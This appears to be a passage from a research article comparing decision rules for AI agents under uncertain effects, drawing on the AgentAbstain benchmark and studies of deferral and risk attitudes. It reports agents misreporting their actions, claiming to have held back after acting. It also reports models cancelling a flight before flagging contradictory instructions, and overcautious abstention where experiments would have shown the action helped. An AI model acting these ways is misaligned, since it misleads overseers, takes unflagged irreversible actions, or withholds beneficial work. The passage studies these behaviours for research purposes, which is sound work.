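CIVeX may currently request a trial of an action even when the bounds show that the action is harmful. The fix is simple, because Rovai's format for recording the evidence behind an action already accepts a sensitivity bound as proof. CIVeX could execute an action if the lower end of the identified set, minus an allowance for sampling error, is above zero, and reject it if the upper end, plus that allowance, is below zero.

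If the bounds include zero and no trial is possible, CIVeX abstains, like an agent that keeps the standard treatment unless the alternative is certain to be better. Its verdicts don't include asking a person, although asking was the best option for several agents in the server example when it had little downside.

### Whether agents notice a reason to stop

*AgentAbstain* tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. Each pair has a task the agent should complete and a copy with one change that means the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that acts at random averages at most 25%.

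There are eight kinds of alteration. The agent could spot five of them from the instructions or the list of tools, and the other three only while working. These are the average scores of the 17 models tested:

| Reason to stop | When the agent could notice | Pairs with both tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient tools | Before acting | 67% |
| Failure of a critical tool | While working | 56% |
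| A risk that emerges during the task | While working | 55% |
| A missing detail | Before acting | 51% |
| An ambiguous action | Before acting | 39% |
| A high-stakes action | Before acting | 36% |
| Conflicting constraints | Before acting | 33% |
| Conflicting evidence | While working | 28% |

Conflicting evidence is the closest of these to partial identification. In one task, a file's data lists its version as 2024, while the official registry lists it as 2025. Agents had much more trouble with such conflicts than with noticing that they lacked a tool.

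The next table gives each model's overall score, and how often it stopped correctly on pairs where it had completed the other task.

| Model | Both tasks right | Stopped correctly, given success on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 77.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.7% | 61.8% |
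| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.7% | 64.0% |
| GLM-5 | 47.8% | 59.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 46.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.9% | 59.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 41.9% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.6% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.7% | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 40.9% |

On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and stopped on 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. Only Opus 4.7 did better at stopping than at completing tasks. Skill at one hardly predicted skill at the other, so a more capable agent isn't necessarily better at stopping. These scores don't show how the stronger models released since then would do.

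The failures differ in how much harm they do. In 17.8% of the tasks where agents should have stopped, they took no critical action but didn't say that anything was wrong. In 19.7% they neither stopped nor objected. In another 2.6% they took the action and then claimed to have held back. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the reason to stop appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already seen it in a tool's output.

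The models also did not hold back more when the task would change something. They stopped correctly on 58.5% of tasks that involved actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only asked for a report. All the decision rules would treat these two kinds of task differently, because a mistaken report usually does less harm than a mistaken deletion.

*AgentAbstain* measures whether an agent notices a problem, which it must do before any rule for handling the problem can help. It doesn't show which decision rule the models follow. Every task has a correct answer, and the score doesn't depend on how large the loss from a mistake would be, so a Bayesian agent and a maximin agent that both understood the instructions would usually behave alike.

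### Doubt about an answer and doubt about an effect

Some methods decide when to defer from how often similar answers were right. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, have three language models debate a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system averages the models' probabilities for each answer. It notes the probability of the leading answer and its lead over the next, then finds the k past debates with the most similar figures. Its lower bound on the chance that the answer is right is

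(share of those k answers that were right) − (allowance for differences between debates) − √(log(12/δ) / 2k).

The last term allows for chance, and δ is the tolerated probability that the bounds fail. The 12 is four rounds multiplied by three values of k (128, 256 and 512). The system uses the highest of the three bounds. If that bound is high enough, the system acts on the answer. Otherwise it continues the debate or, after the fourth round, defers to a person.

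The user sets a budget for how often the system may act on a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues reserve 0.03 of it for failures of the bounds and 0.02 for information lost by reducing a debate to two figures. Even if all 512 similar answers were right and the debates did not differ, the lower bound would be about 0.92. With these settings, the system therefore never acts if the budget is below about 0.13.

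On four of the six test sets, the system acted on 28% to 84% of the questions and was right on 89% to 97% of those. It used 9% to 12% of its error budget, but Wang and colleagues had used training data to choose budgets of which it would use at most about 10%. Answering every question would also have stayed within these budgets. On one test, for example, the budget was 0.33 and the models' final error rate was 0.08. Wang and colleagues also found that a simple confidence cutoff, tuned to act on the same share of questions, was about as accurate. Their method's advantage is that it derives the cutoff from a budget set in advance.

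The method works because quiz questions have known answers. Every past debate therefore has a score, whether or not the system would have acted on its answer, so a longer record improves the estimate. The server log doesn't show the true effect of the change, so this kind of method can't determine whether the change helps.

The two kinds of doubt can also occur separately. An agent may be certain it has written the command an engineer requested but not know whether running it will help. Or it may be unsure which of two commands the engineer meant when either would certainly help.

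In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of 120 papers, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note that some of an agent's uncertainty comes from its tools and environment, and that the agent can't estimate this part by examining itself. They also distinguish the chance that a task will fail from whether stepping in would change the outcome. A high risk of failure is a poor reason to call an engineer if the engineer can't prevent the failure. In their tests on four models, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the number of steps alone.

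### Which rule models' choices resemble

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it failed. Before each decision, the model stated its chance of success. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

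Every model was overconfident, and stayed so even after seeing its own failures. But given their stated probabilities, the models chose much as expected-utility maximisers would. For each level of profit so far, Barkan and colleagues looked for a cutoff such that the model accepted contracts above it and declined those below. These cutoffs predicted nearly all the decisions. At the cutoff p, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility u for a profit of w dollars satisfies

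p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

For instance, if the cutoff were 0.7 at a profit of zero, losing a dollar would count about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were risk averse by this measure.

This is weaker evidence for the Bayesian rule than it seems. The models gave the probability and the decision in the same short reply, which may have made the two more consistent. The prompt told them to maximise profit and decline contracts they weren't confident about, so their choices don't purely reflect their defaults. They may also have set a high cutoff to correct for overconfidence, not because they were averse to risk. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, although its stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and earned roughly nothing.

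Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, measured how closely GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed expected utility when choosing insurance claims to investigate and bets on Ellsberg-style urns. The statistical model makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to

exp(λ × expected utility).

If λ is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as λ grows, it chooses the best option almost every time. When Helzner raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, GPT-4o's estimated λ on the urn task fell from about 110 to 52. If two options differ by 0.02 in expected utility, that drop lowers the chance of choosing the better one from about 90% to 74%. The results for Claude were inconclusive. On the insurance task, the study could not have reliably detected a trend even as large as GPT-4o's.

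Helzner points out that the study can't test for ambiguity aversion, because the model estimates beliefs from the same choices. If an agent avoids bets on urns whose contents are unknown because it considers only the worst case, the model can still fit its choices as those of an expected-utility maximiser with pessimistic beliefs. So neither study can distinguish a Bayesian agent from a maximin agent when the data only bound an effect.

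A more direct test would give a model several versions of the server log. The success rates would stay at 90% with the change and 70% without it, but the share of servers that the engineers had changed would vary. The rules then recommend different things:

| Share the engineers changed | Trust the raw comparison | Bayesian, uniform prior | Maximin | Minimax regret, mixing allowed | Keep the standard |
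|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Change all | Leave alone | Leave alone | Change 48% | Leave alone |
| 40% | Change all | Change all | Leave alone | Change 54% | Leave alone |
| 50% | Change all | Change all | Change all | Change 60% | Leave alone |

A Bayesian with a pessimistic prior could give the same answers as a maximin agent. To tell them apart, testers would also have to ask the model to estimate the success rates of the unobserved outcomes, much as Barkan and colleagues asked for probabilities.

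### What the instructions ask for

Developers and researchers also tell models how to behave when an action might do harm. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) summarizes its aims as a model that is very helpful "while avoiding actions that are unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". These aims conflict when an action may either help or harm, and the summary alone doesn't specify which decision rule to use. If avoiding unsafe actions is a strict condition, the agent should keep the standard option unless the action is certain to be safe. If the agent weighs safety against helpfulness, its rule is closer to the Bayesian one, with extra weight on harm.

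The specification used in *SIGMA* falls between the Bayesian and maximin rules. Under it, an agent accepts a worse expected outcome for less variance where harm may be irreversible. With the uniform prior, applying the change to the servers has an expected result of 0.66 and a standard deviation of about 0.17, compared with 0.62 and 0.12 for leaving them alone. An agent willing to give up 0.04 for the steadier result leaves the servers alone, as a maximin agent does. But variance is an imperfect measure of danger because it also counts unexpectedly good results. Leaving the servers alone keeps at least 42% of them running in every state, yet an agent that cared enough about variance would prefer a policy that always kept exactly 41% running.

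Rovai's prompt for the reasoning models included the instruction "When in doubt, abstain." Taken alone, this resembles the rule of keeping the standard action unless the alternative is certain to be better. But it doesn't distinguish doubt about the size of an effect from doubt about its sign, so an agent following it could refuse a change known to raise the share of working servers by between 0.20 and 0.54. The prompt also included instructions on when to request an experiment, yet Opus abstained in many cases where an experiment would have shown that the action helped.
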